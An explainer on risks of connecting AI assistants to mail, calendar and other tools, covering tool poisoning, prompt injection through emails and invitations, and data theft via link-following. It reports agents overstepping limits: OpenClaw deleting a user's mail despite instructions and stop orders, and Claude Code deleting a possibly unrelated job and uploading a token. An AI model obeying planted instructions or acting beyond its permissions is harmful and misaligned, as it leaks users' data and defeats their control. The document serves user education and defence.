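# User education and warning signs for people who connect AI assistants to other tools

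## How AI tool connections work and how they can go wrong

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. By itself, the model can draft an email but cannot send it. Developers extend what it can do by connecting it to other software, such as a mail account, a calendar or a payment service. An assistant that acts through these connections, as well as answering questions, is called an agent. A tool is a single operation the agent can call, such as "read email" or "create event", and a connector is a package of tools that links the agent to an outside service.

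The terms vary by product. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* calls a connector an "app" and uses "plugin" for a bundle that may contain apps, skills or both. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent, and it may not involve any outside service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in November 2024. With MCP, developers don't have to write a separate link for every combination of AI product and service. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it can run remotely or on the user's own computer.

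Connectors have spread quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), downloads of the MCP software kits for developers recently passed 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Claude's own directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, and millions of people use them every day.

The tools that people install have also shifted from reading data to taking action. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the conversation, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although they make up only 36% of the tools in the collection. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate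 a whole browser or computer. Servers that can make payments are still a small group, but their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein measured usage by downloads, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package, whether or not an agent ever called it. The data leave out connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot, and about 90% of the downloads were for software development, so the 65% describes programmers better than office workers or private users. Still, consumer products have tended to follow developer tools. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in December 2024. Anthropic added ready-made calendar tools in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. Consumer email tools have followed too. Claude's Gmail connector at first found messages and summarised long threads, and it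 can now also send, reply and forward, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) judged in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, which were flexible and loosely specified, so each developer decided how much protection to build in. It wrote for organisations with security staff, and much of its advice, such as scanning a network for unauthorised servers, is of no use to individual users, but the weaknesses it describes affect them too. A new release of MCP in July 2026 addressed part of the criticism by tightening the rules for signing in to services, but it still leaves the approval of individual actions to each application.

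### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected Gmail and Google Calendar to an agent and types "find Friday's invitation and reply". *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides an MCP request like this into nine steps, and the user takes part in very few of them.

When a user connects a Google account to an AI assistant, Google shows a sign-in page with a list of permissions. The range of data and actions the user grants there is called the permission scope, and it can be wide. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses one Gmail scope for reading mail and a larger one for modifying it. When a user enables tools that write, xAI requests only the larger scope, because it already includes reading. The user sees the sign-in page once, and it does not show how the agent will behave from day to day. For example, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains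 that Google's page mentions permission to send email, although Claude by default sends nothing without the user's explicit approval. The scope determines what the connector can do, but when the agent asks for approval depends on settings in the AI product.

The connector also supplies a tool description for each tool, from which the agent learns what the tool does and when to use it. Song and colleagues point out that the model receives the full description while the user sees a simplified version. In the Friday example, the user might see only a line such as "Search your email".

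The application sends the model the user's request, along with the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. The model then picks a tool and issues a tool call, which is one use of a tool together with the data it sends. In this example, the call might be a mail search for the words "Friday" and "invitation". The user may see a short notice that the agent is searching, but often can't see the exact contents of the call, which can include information that wasn't in the request. OpenAI says that an app may use relevant parts of the user's ChatGPT conversations and, if Memory is turned on, stored memories. Someone who asks a design app for a flyer "for my business" may not have to mention that it is a dog-walking business, because the app may get that detail from an earlier conversation or a stored memory.

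Whether the user can stop a tool call depends on the application. Under the current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the model can find and call tools automatically. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call and that applications should make clear which tools the model can use, but it does not prescribe a particular screen or procedure. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications with public code and found that only 37.2% stopped for approval before a tool ran. It also found that 90.8% kept at least a partial log, which helps to reconstruct an accident but does not prevent one. The study counted small hobby projects and popular products equally, so its figures do not measure the share of users who go without approval prompts.

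The MCP server now searches the user's mailbox with the access the user granted at sign-in. Anthropic describes a similar case in which someone in a shared work channel asks Claude to find a free slot on Thursday. Claude privately asks that person about using their connectors and, if they agree, reads the calendar with the account's own access. In our example, the search returns several messages, and their text goes back to the model. The user does not normally see this text, which may include messages they have never opened.

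The agent still has to reply, which could mean using the calendar connector to accept or decline the invitation or mark it as tentative, or using the mail connector to write to the organiser. The model picks one. If the product asks before such actions, the user now sees an approval prompt, which lets them allow or deny the action before the agent takes it. Afterwards the agent reports what it did. Claude's answers include citations with links to the emails or events it used, where these are available. But the model wrote the report, so the user's Sent folder and calendar are better evidence of what happened.

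### Four causes of trouble

The same request can go wrong because of a tool's maker or a stranger who sends the user a message, or without anyone intending harm.

Some tools are built to do harm. Suppose the user has also installed a free meeting helper, described to users as a way to compare time zones. Further down the description, in text that only the model receives, the developer has added an instruction to include recent messages with every lookup. When the agent looks for Friday's invitation, it calls the helper and passes it the messages as ordinary input. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Song and colleagues also describe a version in which the harmful tool's description changes how the agent uses a trusted one. The damage would then come through the genuine Gmail connector, and it could happen even if the user never knowingly used the helper, as long as the helper was connected.

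A tool can also change after the user has approved it. The NSA warns that an MCP server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or reach new data without fresh approval, and that users often do not learn of the change. It cites a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server of their own. The second server showed a harmless instruction at installation, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. Such changes need not be malicious. PromptArmor, a security company, counted 21 read-only connectors that had gained tools to create, edit or delete content. For example, a calendar connector that a user approved to look up meetings could gain the ability to cancel them.

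In the third case, none of the tools is malicious, but the invitation contains an attack. Its sender has added a sentence to the event's description asking any AI system that reads it for a copy of the latest messages about invoices. The agent opens the invitation because the user told it to, and then treats the sentence as part of its task. This is called prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) lists documents, web pages and emails as places where an attacker can put such instructions. The attacker needs neither the user's password nor a click from the user, and may need only an email address to reach a mailbox. Some agents can also start work without a new request from the user. For example, OpenAI lets eligible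 users set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger's email can trigger the agent, although the task pauses if an action needs approval.

Finally, an agent can overstep or make a mistake without an attacker being involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes steps the user would not approve, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what an action will affect. Its examples come from Claude Code, an agent for programmers. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another case, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token, in effect a password, to an internal cluster. An agent doing office work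 could make similar errors. If two invitations mention Friday, it might answer the wrong one. It might also accept when the user meant to decline, or cancel a dentist's appointment to make room. The last of these is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. An attack can also cause overreach, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether an attacker was involved.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, argue that MCP blurs the line between attack and accident. A planted document can mislead a model into believing it has the authority to delete a database, and a model that misunderstands a tool can send private data to a public log. That seems right from the user's point of view, since in both cases the user sees an action they didn't ask for. But the remedy still depends on the cause. Removing a suspect connector does not block malicious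 instructions that arrive by ordinary email, and an agent can answer the wrong invitation even when all its connectors are trustworthy.

### What a user needs to know

People can use connectors sensibly without understanding the protocol, but they need to know a few facts about agents. Some of these facts conflict with habits formed using ordinary software.

The language models that run AI agents follow instructions they find in content, and they cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from those an attacker has put in a web page, an email or a calendar event, according to a Model Context Protocol post on tool labels (2026). A human assistant who opened a calendar invitation and found an order to forward the invoices would know that the order did not come from the boss. A model may not, because it receives both the user's request and the invitation as text to work from. Filters and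 better training can make planted instructions less likely to succeed, but users should assume that anything an agent reads could influence what it does next.

The agent acts under the user's name and with the user's access. Anthropic says Claude mirrors the permissions the user already has in Google Workspace. The agent therefore cannot open a colleague's private files, but when asked to find one invitation, it may be able to search the entire mailbox. Anyone who receives its reply will assume it came from the user. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could receive blanket access to act for the user across public and private projects. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private material and post it publicly.

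A tool's developer writes its description, so the description does not prove what the tool does. Servers can use standard labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the protocol treats these labels as hints. MCP's maintainers note that an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Users may never see even accurate labels, since as of March 2026 the maintainers knew of no application that displayed them in its approval prompts. A listing in an official directory is also limited evidence of what a tool does. Anthropic tells users that verification of a connector "isn't a security audit". On its directory page for the *Defense.com Threat Analysis* connector, the company warns that it cannot verify that tools will work as intended or that they won't change.

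Connections can do things together that none of them could do alone. The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A calendar connector that only reads events cannot leak anything by itself. But in one demonstration that the maintainers describe, researchers combined a calendar connector with a tool that runs code on the user's computer, and exploited the pair with just a malicious event description. The maintainers say the risk belongs to the session, not to any single server. Judging whether a connector is safe therefore requires knowing what else is connected. A Gmail connector can supply all three parts of the trifecta by itself, because it gives access to private messages, strangers can write to the inbox, and it can send email.

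Lastly, typing an instruction to the agent does not enforce a limit. If a user writes "never send anything without checking with me", the agent will probably comply, but the instruction is only more text in the model's input, and the tool that sends mail works exactly as before. A limit holds when something outside the model enforces it, such as a permission the user never granted or a tool the user has switched off. Product settings can also mislead users. In ChatGPT, the app permission settings control only when the agent asks before using an app. They do not change what the app can access. To remove that access, a user has to disconnect the app or have an administrator disable it.

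## The view that informed users should supervise their tools

One response to these risks is to have users supervise their agents. People who connect an agent to their accounts would learn how it can go wrong, watch what it does, and refuse or stop anything they do not want. Supporters of this view still want filters and other technical safeguards, but they would give the user the final say.

### The case for supervision

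Only the user knows what the user meant. In the example of Friday's invitation, accepting and declining are both ordinary calendar actions, and inspecting the calendar connector would not show which one the user wanted. The same is true of moving data between apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* covers Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks using a person's files, browser and apps. It warns that Claude might analyse figures in Excel and move a chart into PowerPoint without a direct instruction. That is helpful if the presentation is for the same team, but it could be a leak if it is for a client.

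Users know what they asked for, so they are in a better position than the agent to object. An agent can infer a good deal from the conversation and ask when it is unsure, but it first has to detect a reason to ask, and a successful prompt injection misleads the same model that would have to detect it.

Supporters can also point out that no technical safeguard is complete. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in the company's internal tests of an extension that lets Claude click and type on websites. But an attacker can easily send the same message to many thousands of people. The tests also used attack techniques already known to work, and Anthropic warns that new ones may emerge. Safeguards outside the model can fail too. By default, Cowork limited outgoing internet traffic to a list of approved domains, to make it harder for attackers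 to steal users' files through planted instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported that PromptArmor had found a way around the limit.

These failures show that filters need a backup, but not that users can provide it. An attack that gets past a filter may also look normal to a person, so the argument works only if users and filters tend to miss different attacks. There is some reason to think they do, because a filter looks for signs of an attack, while a user can compare an action with the original request. For example, a politely worded email to an unknown address might get past a filter but still surprise the user whose name is on it.

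The third argument is that people are entitled to decide which risks to take with their own data. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that some users may be comfortable with risks the industry has not yet fully addressed, and that users should be able to decide whether and how to use the features that carry them. A freelancer might reasonably accept a small chance of a leak to save an hour a day on email, while someone in a legal dispute with an employer might not, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. The argument is weaker when the risk also falls on other people. A mailbox contains messages from friends, clients and colleagues who never agreed to let an agent read them.

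Another argument for user supervision is based on responsibility. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks. If users have to answer for an action, they should be able to stop it. Critics can reply that users should not have to answer for actions they had no realistic chance of stopping.

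### How companies ask users to supervise

The Model Context Protocol has recommended from the start that a person should always be able to deny a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, repeats the wording of the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The recommendation uses "SHOULD" in capitals, which in technical standards means that developers can depart from it for good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. An application that never asks the user for approval can therefore still comply with the protocol, and Majeed and colleagues found that most of the public applications they examined did not stop to ask.

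The maintainers also recommend that applications show users the inputs to a tool call before sending it, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. For a supervisor, seeing the inputs may matter more than the approval prompt. A request to "compare time zones" from the harmful meeting helper described earlier looks harmless until the user sees that the call also contains their recent messages.

ChatGPT's developer mode lets people connect MCP servers of their own choosing, including ones that can change data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the setting "powerful but dangerous" and says it is for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely. OpenAI tells users to watch for prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information.

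People no longer have to turn on developer mode to add a custom MCP server to ChatGPT. Under the current instructions in OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, those whose plan and workspace allow it can add one from the Plugins page. For each server, they review a risk warning and tick a box marked "I understand and want to continue". A separate warning for each server is better than a single developer mode switch because it comes closer to the decision it concerns. Oddly, though, users tick the box before they review the tools that ChatGPT has found on the server. They also can't assume that someone else has checked the server, because OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that the company does not vet or certify custom MCP apps, although it blocks known malicious domains and screens some activity.

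OpenAI uses a more general warning, the "Elevated Risk" label, in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent, Codex. The label's icon is an exclamation mark inside a shield. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company applies the label when the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address a feature's risks, most often prompt injection. Guidance on the risk typically appears next to the label, often behind a "Learn more" link. In Codex, for example, the settings screen for internet access explains what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate. The label describes a type of feature, so it cannot alert users to a particular tool that has started to misbehave.

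In an easily missed note on the help page, OpenAI also says that labelled features are optional, early-access offerings that its standard representations and warranties for generally available services do not cover. It advises people to turn these features on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. OpenAI did not mention the exclusion in its February announcement of the label. It plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges that the risks are reasonably mitigated, so a feature without the label may still carry some risk.

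Anthropic puts more weight on watching the agent at work. It tells Cowork users to watch for Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or for the task growing beyond the request, and to stop it immediately if something feels off. It says they shouldn't expect to check every command. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives much the same advice. For connectors that Anthropic has not verified, Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* also tells users to pay attention to what goes into and comes out of each tool, watch for changes in how tools behave, and choose "Allow always" only for tools they trust to run unsupervised.

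*Claude Cowork Safety*, an article by the software agency NineTwoThree, quotes Willison as saying that it isn't fair to tell ordinary non-programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". That phrase is still on the Cowork page. His objection seems right, since few office workers know what such an action looks like. Anthropic's question about unexpected files and websites is better, because people can answer it without knowing anything about prompt injection.

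Informed users also have to keep their knowledge up to date. According to the Cowork page in late October 2026, Claude always asked before permanently deleting files, in any mode. By November, Anthropic had added an exception to the page for computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. Whether or not the product had changed, someone who had learned the October rule could no longer rely on it.

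### What a supervisor needs

To prevent a mistake, supervisors need to understand the task, see what the agent is about to do, judge the consequences, and have time to refuse. If one is missing, the others are of limited use. For example, a user who notices a wrong email address only after the agent has sent the message cannot prevent the mistake.

Products differ most in what they show the user and when the user can refuse:

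| Product and setting | What the user can see | When the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Always ask" | The app and the proposed action | Before ChatGPT reads app data or changes anything |
| ChatGPT, "Allow read actions" | The app and the proposed change | Before changes only |
| ChatGPT developer mode | The full input and output of each tool call | By default, before each write action, unless the user has saved an approval for that conversation |
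| Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve" | A plan listing websites and the intended approach | Before the plan starts, and again before sensitive actions |
| Claude Cowork, "Automatically approve" | The work as it happens | When Claude pauses to ask, or if the user stops the task in time |
| Claude Cowork, scheduled tasks | Past runs | Often only after the task has finished |
| Claude's Research feature with connectors | Tool calls may run automatically | Before the research starts, by switching tools off |

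The plan in Claude in Chrome is the most useful aid to understanding a task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that users can approve the plan or ask for changes, and that Claude then works independently within it. Most people can compare a short list of websites with what they had in mind, which is easier than assessing 30 separate clicks. A plan is less useful when people hand over a task because they don't know how to do it. Someone who asks an agent to reconcile a year of invoices, for example, may not know which steps are normal.

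What users see can be incomplete or misleading. Developer mode shows whole tool calls, but in JSON, a text format meant for programs. A patient user might still spot an unfamiliar email address. Some apps also display widgets, interactive panels inside the chat that the app's developer designs, so part of what users rely on to check a tool comes from its maker. OpenAI lists misleading widgets that encourage unsafe actions among the risks of custom apps.

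The products give the least help with judging consequences. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* has a useful list of actions that may need more care, such as sending messages, deleting files, changing sharing settings and making purchases. But a prompt to share a file looks the same whether the file contains a lunch menu or everyone's salaries. Developer mode also relies on a tool's own label to tell reading from writing, and treats tools without a read-only label as write tools. This default is sensible for honest servers, but a false read-only label might let a tool avoid the confirmation prompt. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server.

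Whether users get a chance to refuse an action often depends on settings they may not have chosen. The side panel of Claude in Chrome starts in "Automatically approve" when it runs as a Cowork session, so Claude checks its own actions and pauses only when it finds a reason to. OpenAI's whitepaper says in one passage that write operations in custom apps are designed to always require the user's confirmation, but in another that administrators may let ChatGPT ask only before important or sensitive actions. An employee who had read only the first passage might expect a prompt before every write operation and not get one.

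Anthropic accepts that users cannot monitor scheduled tasks in real time while they are away. It advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo, and recommends checking the results after each run. It also tells people who use Research with custom connectors to switch off, before they begin, any tools that can change data. This advice is sound, but it restricts the agent in advance because supervision would come too late.

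### What the view predicts

If this view is right, people who understand how agents go wrong, and who can see an action in time to stop it, should notice and refuse misbehaviour more often than people who have had no explanation. They should also allow ordinary actions, since someone who refuses everything avoids harm only by giving up the agent's help. They should still do both after weeks of routine use, when almost every prompt they have seen was harmless.

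A test of this view has to include both harmless and harmful actions and record what users could see when they decided whether to approve each one. If users miss an attack because the product hid the relevant tool call, the product needs fixing, but the view could still be right. The evidence against the view would be much stronger if informed users saw the harmful action, had time to refuse, and approved it anyway.

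## The view that users should limit access before a task begins

A second view is that users should rely on supervision as little as possible and decide, before a task begins, what the agent can read and change. A supervisor can prevent harm only by noticing it in time. An agent without access to someone's tax records cannot leak them, even if no one is watching.

### The case for deciding in advance

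In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email in bulk anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that she ordered it to stop from her phone, without success, and had to rush to the computer it was running on. She understood the risks and objected at once, but that wasn't enough to protect her email. With read-only access, OpenClaw could not have deleted any of it.

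Limits also take less attention than supervision. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw. They separate gates, which a user sets once and doesn't have to watch, from requests, which the user has to answer while the agent works. Users who found the agent's work useful had typically set limits beforehand or checked the results afterwards. They complained about requests, especially when the agent asked again about steps they had already approved. The posts, which were sorted by a language model, support the claim about attention but don't show whether people with tighter limits came to less harm.

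For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Many were unsure what their agents did behind the scenes, and participants were generally more comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access. An office worker is unlikely to see more of what an agent does than these practitioners did.

A limit also works when an attack goes unrecognised. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study whose attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Defences have improved since. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions. That weakens the case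 for putting up with inconvenient limits, at least in that product. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, asks for more independent confirmation and says he still wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limits also contain the damage from honest mistakes.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Users can therefore prevent this theft by removing the agent's access to any one of the three. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that AI companies cannot protect people who combine tools from different sources, so users have to avoid the combination themselves.

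An assistant's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove, but it can be hard to spot. Any tool that opens web addresses can send data, because an address can itself contain the data. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude, which could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, the agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could pass data to an attacker when the user opened them. Few users would have expected either tool to send data out, so it is safer to switch off a whole connection than to guess which of its tools could leak data.

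The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a broader limit for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three in one session, a person should approve the agent's actions, or they should go through another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

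The third item covers deleting files and making bookings as well as sending data, so the rule applies to more kinds of harm than the trifecta does. Willison liked the rule but later cautioned that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data, a point he also posted to a forum as simonw (2025). For example, a malicious web page might get an agent to publish an attacker's text on the user's public blog. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

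For a user, a new session usually means a new chat, which helps only if the user switches off the connectors the new task doesn't need. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Case Study* (2026) that planted instructions can stay in an agent's long-term memory and take effect in a later session.

### Removing one connection at a time

Suppose an assistant can read, send and delete mail, can read, edit and share cloud files, and can browse the web and fill in forms. A stranger sends an email instructing it to find the user's latest tax return and forward it. With all these tools connected, the assistant has the access it needs to do this.

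| Connection removed | Theft that remains possible | Other harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Web | An email gets the assistant to forward messages or files | Deleted mail or files; messages sent in the user's name |
| Cloud files | An email or web page gets it to forward messages, including old attachments and password-reset links | Deleted mail; messages sent in the user's name; unwanted forms submitted |
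| Mail | A web page or shared document gets it to send a file's contents to a website | Deleted or altered files; unwanted forms submitted |

Removing any single connector reduces what the user can lose but leaves the whole trifecta in place. Mail and the web both bring in untrusted content and can both send data out, while mail and cloud files both hold private data. Users therefore need to consider what the remaining connectors can do, not just how many there are.

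A better arrangement is to switch off the web and make mail and files read-only. The assistant can still find the tax return and draft a reply, but it has no tool for sending or deleting anything. A planted instruction could still distort the assistant's summary, or put a link in its answer that leaks data when the user clicks it. The user sends the reply by hand, which takes a few seconds. For web research, the user can open a separate chat with mail and files switched off.

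### Limits that users can set

Read-only access is the obvious first step, but sign-in pages often don't offer the choice a user wants. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's Marketplace. Zotero, a citation manager, requests full access to every file in a user's Google Drive, although it only needs to read and edit citations in particular documents. Canvas, a learning platform, also requests full access but only reads files. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that these permissions cover types of action, not the user's particular task. Someone who wants an agent to send one reply has to let it send any email to anyone.

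Users often do not understand the scopes they are offered, which is one objection to limiting access in advance. But when an app demands a whole Drive, even a user who understands the page perfectly cannot choose the right scope. The user can instead give the app a new account's Drive that holds one folder. IMDA likewise recommends accounts that exist only for the agent. A user could also set up a second mailbox and forward only travel bookings to it, so that a leak would expose those bookings rather than years of correspondence. A separate computer protects the files on the main one, but it does not protect the user's mail if they sign in to their usual account on the separate computer.

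Password-reset messages need particular care because whoever controls an inbox can reset the passwords of other accounts. For this reason, Rishi Bhargava puts email first, ahead of passwords and payment information, in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. Bhargava co-founded an identity security company and has an interest in the subject, but the danger is real. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward reset messages to a stranger and then delete them, so the user might never see them. Someone who wants an agent in their main mailbox can have their bank and other important services send reset messages to an address the agent can't read. For payments, withholding card details is safest. Willison advises programmers to give agents only credentials with strict spending limits, and a prepaid card with a small balance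 would similarly limit what an agent can spend when shopping.

Users should also keep fewer connectors active at once. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, tells them to watch for dangerous combinations of tools. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that permissions can stay valid across sessions and that an agent may later use them in ways the user did not expect. Connectors can also change after approval, so users need to review their choices from time to time.

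Some tasks do require an agent to send, buy or delete. For these, a user can require approval for actions that are hard to undo and let the rest run without it. This requirement should be a product setting, since a typed instruction failed in Yue's case. Requiring approval also brings back some of the weaknesses of supervision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 non-experts in which rules set in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action, largely because most people chose "ask".

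### Lockdown Mode and the cost of tight limits

OpenAI offers a ready-made set of limits for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began opening to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, eligible users turn it on in their security settings. ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing can't carry data to an attacker's site. It also loses agent mode, deep research and the ability to download files for analysis. On personal accounts, the mode blocks apps from making changes or getting live data when that would conflict with its protections.

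Lockdown Mode restricts the last part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out. Its restrictions are fixed, so they don't depend on a model recognising an attack. A planted instruction in an uploaded file can still lead to a wrong answer, and data could still leak through apps that remain available. The mode does not affect network access in Codex. In workplaces, administrators decide which apps stay on. Willison welcomed the mode but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

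Tight limits remove much of what makes an agent useful. For example, a user who turns on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode can no longer hand over a whole task in agent mode. OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode is "not intended for everyone" and lets personal users turn it off for a single chat, but people are most likely to do so when a task needs the riskier features.

The case for limiting access before a task begins is strong for some tasks and weak for others. Summarising an inbox does not require permission to send mail, and comparing printers does not require access to mail at all. But an agent that answers customers' emails from the user's files must read private data and untrusted content and be able to send messages, so limits can only narrow which files it reads and whom it writes to. People may also loosen limits that get in their way. Ma and colleagues found that some OpenClaw users gave the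 agent more access even when nothing had gone wrong.

No single set of limits suits everyone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 203 people in the US what data they would let an imaginary future assistant use. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), preferences varied widely between people, and the same person might share their location with one app but not another. A few decisions at set-up may therefore not be enough for someone who uses an agent for many different tasks, although they can still prevent the worst losses.

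### OpenClaw and Singapore's advice to individuals

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's mail, made these choices urgent for many more people. It is open-source, runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by May 2026 more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, making it the site's sixth most-starred project, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Stars measure interest rather than use, but reports of how people set it up are worrying. Sims writes in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that some users gave it their credit card details. James Wilson, a technology editor, told Krebs on Security that far too many people were installing it on personal devices without isolating it first.

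With ChatGPT or Claude, a company sets and maintains the default limits. OpenClaw leaves much more of this to the person who installs it. By default, it can open any file that the user's account can open. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists students and office workers among the people now exposed to its risks. As OpenClaw became popular, people without training therefore had to make decisions that a company's security staff would normally make.

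Governments began to respond. Chinese agencies and state-owned companies warned staff in early 2026 not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) also addressed individuals. CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published on 28 May, draws on the IMDA case study from two weeks earlier and gives individuals six pieces of advice:

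- Don't install the open-source version on a device that contains sensitive data.
- Run it under an account with as few privileges as possible, not an administrator account.
- Don't let it get at sensitive data, such as passwords or financial records.
- Add a skill only if its source is trustworthy and its origin can be checked.
- Decide which steps need human approval, especially high-stakes and irreversible ones.
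- Install updates promptly, and regularly replace the keys and tokens that give the agent access to other services.

A patient non-expert could follow the first three, although they may need a second computer. The fourth is harder because IMDA suggests choosing skills with public source code and checking what that code does with files and passwords, which most people can't do. The case study draws on the experience of government technologists and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, who know far more about security than most of the individuals CSA is advising.

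IMDA also recommends testing limits before relying on them, which non-experts can do. A user can ask the agent to open a file it should not be able to reach. They can also fill a folder with unimportant copies, tell the agent to "clean up the folder", and see whether it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. These tests are easier than interpreting OpenClaw's settings. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's permission lists apply at four levels, with complex rules about which takes priority. A user can easily write a valid rule that does not do what they meant, and an audit may not catch the error.

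IMDA says accepting OpenClaw's risks should be an intentional decision, not the result of overlooked defaults. But those defaults are permissive, so people who don't know to change them accept the risks without deciding to. A 2026 study of 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* also advises users to restrict permissions and isolate the agent. But it concludes that developers should build such controls into the agent instead of leaving them as advice.

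## The view that developers and providers should carry the burden

Supervising an agent and limiting its access both leave most of the work to the user. Many security researchers would give that work to the companies and developers that make agents and connectors, because those makers can see how the system works and change it.

An AI provider can read the full tool descriptions that users rarely see, compare how a connector behaves across thousands of accounts, and decide which tools are on by default. When Anthropic fixed the flaw that let a website spell out a Claude user's name through links, the fix also protected people who had never heard of the attack, while a user who knew about it could have protected only their own account.

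Makers also decide how much attention their products demand. If a million people each spend five seconds a day on one extra prompt, they spend about 1,400 hours a day in total. A maker doesn't pay for those hours, so it has little reason to limit the prompts. It also gains customers from a risky feature, while users may bear much of the loss if the warning fails.

### Why people ignore security advice

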